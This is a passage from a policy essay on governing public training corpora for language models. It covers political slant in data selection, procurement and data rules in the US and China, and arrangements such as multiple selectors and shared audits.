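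Parties, newspapers and the public could suggest subjects, and the testers would choose among them by a rule fixed in advance. They should keep the questions secret until after the test, because a developer that knew them could fine-tune its model to give balanced answers to those questions alone. After each test they would publish the questions and all the results, and write new questions for the next release. Funders should commit the money for several years, so that they can't end the testing over an unwelcome result.

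The testers also need to see the rejected works. Otherwise they can count how many works the body refused as "low quality" but can't check whether the label was accurate.

### How a biased corpus could pass

A selecting body could keep an accurate record and still favour the government by never asking its critics for texts. A campaign group that never hears about the corpus won't submit anything, so the record will contain no refusal. The body could also commission new explanations of government policy from friendly academics. Their wording would differ from the ministry's, so a search for copied passages would find nothing.

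A test with 780 questions will usually miss a two-point shift in a model's answers, but five tranches that each cause such a shift could together move the answers by ten points. To detect the combined shift, the testers would have to compare a model trained on the whole public corpus with one trained on none of it.

Comparing the corpus with everything published in a country fails to detect slant if the government controls most of what gets published. A Hungarian corpus from 2025, for example, could have included 90 percent of every outlet's reports and still favoured Orbán.

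A single scandal is the easiest thing to hide, because the body could record the few missing texts as poor scans or duplicates. The 780 questions might not cover the scandal, and the missing texts would barely affect the counts. A journalist who had covered the scandal could notice the gap within minutes by searching a list of titles, so the body should publish a searchable list even for newspapers whose articles it can't release.

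## Deciding who may use the corpus, who must, and who may build another

A selecting body has little power over developers who can get the same texts elsewhere. It has far more if nobody else may train on those texts, or if the law requires developers to use its corpus. Governments can also influence training without running a corpus, by buying only certain models or banning certain training data.

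### One omission under different rules

Suppose ten companies make chatbots in a small country, and the selecting body leaves every newspaper article about a procurement scandal out of the corpus. If use of the corpus is voluntary, perhaps four of the companies train on it, and two of those also buy newspaper licences. If the other six get the articles from publishers, only two of the ten chatbots are trained without them. If the selecting body is the only lawful source of newspaper text, all ten are trained without them, whether or not the companies use the corpus.

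| Arrangement | Who decides what models learn from | What a developer who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use beside rival corpora | Each developer | Use another corpus or add the missing texts |
| Exclusive access to copyrighted text | The selecting body, for text that only it can supply | Train without that text |
| Purchasing rules | Developers who want to please the buyer | Give up government contracts |
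| Binding rules on training data | The regulator, and developers who interpret its rules | Leave the market |

A law could make one body the only source of copyrighted text, but a contract can have nearly the same effect. Norway's library is not allowed to pass its newspaper corpus to other developers, so a company that wanted the same text would have to negotiate with the publishers itself. A large American company could probably afford that. A Norwegian start-up might build on the library's Borealis models instead, and would then inherit the library's choice of newspapers.

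The library may need exclusive rights to get any newspapers at all, because publishers have more reason to sign if only one library can have their archive. In return, the selecting body should have less freedom to refuse newspapers. The statute could require it to admit every newspaper that meets published criteria and wants to take part. The statute could also require the licensing organisation to offer other developers the same terms after a few years.

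If a law required every chatbot sold to schools to be trained on the corpus, developers could dilute it with other text, but they couldn't drop it after a bad release. A ministry could get the same result without a law by having its schools buy only models trained on the corpus. Schools could instead test how well each model handles the national language and the curriculum, and buy whichever does best. Developers would then have reason to use the corpus only if it improved their models.

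### The American government as a buyer

President Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), says models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its definition of DEI includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

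The order gives developers wide discretion. They may build a partisan judgement into a model if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it, and they can meet the second condition by disclosing the model's system instruction or test results.

The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask about pretraining, including any training abroad and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. They can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The guidance expires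 on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then wrote a standard contract clause. The March 2026 draft also named DEI as a dogma that vendors may not program a model to favour, according to *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). The final clause, in effect since 19 October, is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA removed the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

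Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text was less open to political abuse than the drafts, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language for enforcing the two principles. Each part of the military can adapt that language. The order and the budget office's guidance both remain in force, so how strict a contract is depends partly on which agency is buying.

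None of these rules prescribes a corpus, and developers can usually satisfy them with documentation or changes in post-training. But a vague test can still affect which texts they choose. A developer who can't predict what officials will consider ideological might drop sociology journals about racism without any official asking for it, and then sell the same model to everyone else.

The GSA clause favours open corpora in one respect, because contractors don't have to impose its requirements about foreign origin and control on suppliers of fully open models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a model counts as fully open only if anyone can inspect its training data, among other conditions. A foreign model could therefore qualify if all its training text were publicly available, but not if it were trained on Norway's licensed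 newspapers.

### China's limits on training data

China regulates the training data itself. Its current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to AI services for the public and mainly targets those that could shape public opinion. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that explains AI rules, notes that such standards become binding in practice once regulators cite them. Under an earlier version, in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers were to submit a safety assessment when they registered a service.

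Providers check their data and their models at several stages:

| Stage | What the provider checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting | A random sample from each source | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| After collecting | A random sample from each source | At most 5% |
| Content filtering, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
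| Content filtering, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Finished model | A sample of its answers | At least 90% acceptable |

The two checks on filtering come from an appendix of reference methods, while the other limits are in the main text.

"Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 risks. Many of them, such as pornography, defamation and discrimination by sex or age, would worry any developer. The list opens with violations of "socialist core values". These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and "harming the national image", which an accurate report on a mining disaster could do.

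The 5 percent limit applies to whole sources, so it can exclude far more than the content it targets. Suppose a news site has 100,000 articles, and 6,000 of them fall under one of the risks. A provider may not collect anything from the site, including the 94,000 harmless articles. But the standard defines a source as a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If the same articles are part of a large open dataset with only 1 percent prohibited content, the dataset passes, and of these articles the provider needs to filter out only the 6,000. Whether a critical newspaper is included in the corpus may therefore depend on how the provider obtained its articles.

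The limits also allow some prohibited content. In the manual check, 160 of 4,000 items may fail, equivalent to 400,000 documents in a corpus of ten million. But a company that fears the regulator will probably filter more strictly than the standard requires. The appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, so the selection rule can in practice change about 50 times a year.

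Providers need several sources for each language, so they can't train on the *People's Daily* corpus alone. They may buy text only from suppliers who vouch for its origin, quality and safety and provide evidence. A party newspaper can do that more easily than a small independent site, which gives developers a reason to prefer the official text even where no rule requires it. Foreign text must be "reasonably combined" with domestic text, though the standard sets no ratio. The Chinese term for "foreign" includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, so the rule would cover Taiwan's public corpus.

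Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and iFlytek helped to draft the standard they must now follow. CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so hard. If China does enforce them, developers can't avoid the limits by switching to another corpus, because the same limits apply to every corpus.

### The case for a public corpus

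Without a public corpus, companies choose the texts in private. The training data summaries the EU requires would hardly help anyone find a slant in those texts, even if every company published one. A statute can require a public body to publish its selection rule, its weights and its refusals, and voters can punish a government that interferes with that body. Customers can leave a company, but they rarely know enough about its training data to have a reason to leave.

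Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for text in a language with a few million speakers. Training on newspapers improved Norway's test models a good deal, but someone had to digitise and license the newspapers first. *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the research centre The GovLab, reports that India's Bhashini programme collects text in all 22 of the country's official languages, partly from volunteers. A company that trained mainly on text already online would have little in some of those languages.

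The strongest argument against opponents of a public corpus is that governments influence training data even when nobody selects it. State outlets publish their articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs, so an unselected corpus favours the governments that publish the most. A country that rejects a public corpus for fear of state influence may therefore get more of it, some from other states. Using public money to license newspapers would address the imbalance directly.

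### The case against it

Companies also make bad selections, but their selections differ from each other's. A person who doubts one chatbot's account of a land reform can ask another. If both chatbots got their information about the reform from the same public corpus, they will tend to leave out the same things, and the second account will seem to confirm the first.

Unlike a web crawl, a public corpus also has official authority. Teachers and judges may trust a model because the national library chose its training texts, although the library earned its reputation by preserving books and has hardly any experience with sampling weights.

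The corpus outlasts the government that set it up, too. If independent bodies lose their independence at the uncertain rate of one in sixteen a year, the chance that a given body does so at least once in 20 years is about 72 percent:

1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

A well-funded corpus that most developers rely on would be worth taking over, and its new managers would benefit from its history of independence.

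A free public corpus can also weaken its rivals. Donors may stop supporting a non-profit corpus in the same language, and publishers who receive a steady payment from the state may lose interest in licensing their work to others. Developers would then have no alternative to the public corpus, even though the law would not require them to use it.

The two cases differ mainly on whether developers have other corpora to use. In English they do, so a public corpus could do little harm and isn't much needed. Norwegian or Sami needs public money far more and has far fewer rival corpora, so the people who select the texts have the most power in the languages that most need a public corpus. That is a reason to build the corpus but divide the choice of texts among several bodies.

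| | State body | Company | Non-profit or open project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put pressure on the selectors | Ministers, through appointments and budgets | Owners, large customers and regulators | Donors and whoever lends the computing |
| What it is most likely to leave out | Critics of the government, after capture | Languages with few customers | Recent copyrighted text |
| What outsiders can inspect | Whatever the licences allow | A summary at best | Usually the whole corpus |
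| What can correct a bad selection | A court, an election or a new board | Customers who leave | Anyone who copies the corpus and changes it |

### Rivals that share the same gaps

The GovLab counted 60 collections of data for AI that communities or institutions govern together, in more than 20 countries. In June 2025, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Common Pile, one of the largest sets of openly licensed and public-domain text, as a successor to an earlier dataset of unlicensed text.

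Common Corpus is larger still, with 2.267 trillion tokens, including at least a billion in each of 33 languages. Anyone may use it, but a company, the French start-up Pleias, selects the texts. The French culture ministry also supported the work, according to *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (2026), an article on the copyright blog Walled Culture. Pleias filtered out text with low educational content, which may well favour official prose.

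These projects give developers more choice over who selects the texts than over the texts themselves. Both accept only text that is free to use, so they contain a lot of government documents and old books and very little recent journalism. Many of the cultural works in Common Corpus date from the 18th and 19th centuries. If the ministry's account of a reform is the only one that is free to use, a dozen open corpora will all contain that account. A public newspaper licence that non-profit projects could also use would add more variety than another open corpus.

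A federation of libraries divides the choice of texts among institutions. If 12 national libraries each supply the texts from their own country, a government that captures one of them can't change what the other 11 supply. But that government does control nearly all the text in its own language. A federation therefore protects Norwegian readers from this only if several Norwegian institutions take part, such as universities and city libraries.

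Creative Commons Greece (2026) reports that heritage institutions are also becoming more hesitant to share. AI companies' crawlers strain their servers, and the institutions get nothing in return.

Communities can hold data themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes data trusts, in which a trustee has to act in the interest of the people the data concerns, and cooperatives, in which members own the organisation that manages it. Jernite and colleagues wanted communities to share in the profits from their language, and wanted local knowledge to take precedence in local decisions. A Sami association could use a trust or cooperative to decide which recordings and stories developers may train on, and for what purpose. The association would then be selecting material too, so a Sami writer who disagreed with its leaders would need a right of appeal as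 much as any other author.

### One deposit, several selections

A country can also have one institution store the texts and others choose among them. The national library would store every lawful work once, labelled with its publisher and date. Several independent bodies, such as a university, a writers' association and a non-profit, would each publish a list giving every work a sampling weight, with zero for works it excludes. Developers would pick one list or combine several, and the library's software would assemble the corpus.

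The way developers combine the lists determines how much one captured selector can do. Suppose one of three selectors has come under the ministry's control:

| | Selector A | Selector B | Captured selector | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry documents | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Critical newspaper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the three selectors' weights are averaged, the captured selector nearly doubles the weight of the ministry's documents and cuts the newspaper's by a third. The median, the middle of the three values, stays at one for both. A government would have to capture two of the three selectors to control the median, which is harder if different organisations appoint and pay them.

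Extra selectors cost little compared with digitising and licensing, which the library pays for once. A small country might still struggle to find enough qualified people. Newspaper licences would also have to cover every selection. Norway's contract lets universities train research models on the newspapers, so a Norwegian university could probably try a second selection now if the library agreed.

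The library remains the weak point because a minister who controls it could close the deposit to every selector at once. This arrangement makes a second copy outside the ministry's control even more important.

### Who enforces the rules

Someone has to make both selectors and developers follow the rules. Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed together for centuries. Her findings contradicted the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that people ruin any resource they share unless private ownership or outside force prevents it. He reasoned that each user gains from taking more while everyone shares the harm.

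Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's eight principles for lasting commons to AI, and several of them concern enforcement. In a commons that follows them, the monitors are users or answer to users, penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence, and disputes go to a quick, cheap local forum. Most people who live under the rules can also help change them.

For a corpus, this suggests that neither the ministry nor the selecting body should choose the auditor. Libraries, publishers, universities and developers that use the corpus could appoint one together. A developer who changed the default weights without disclosing it would first receive a warning, then face a public notice, and finally lose access to further releases. Selectors who left out a work without recording a reason would have to restore it and explain the omission. If they did this repeatedly, another panel would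 take over their decisions.

The comparison with fisheries is imperfect because copying a corpus doesn't use it up. People's time for checking and documenting it is limited, though, and a company that downloads the corpus can leave that work to others. A chatbot's users also can't see that an article is missing, the way people who fish can see a neighbour's nets. The developers who would help appoint the auditor aren't the people a slanted corpus misleads, and they may care more about test scores than about balance. Readers therefore need a say too, for instance through a citizens' panel.

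Garrido-Merchán's article classifies institutions and doesn't test whether Ostrom's principles keep the managers of a training corpus honest. One of the principles is that outside authorities don't challenge the users' right to organise themselves. This principle describes a condition under which shared management has lasted, but it doesn't protect users against a government that decides to interfere.
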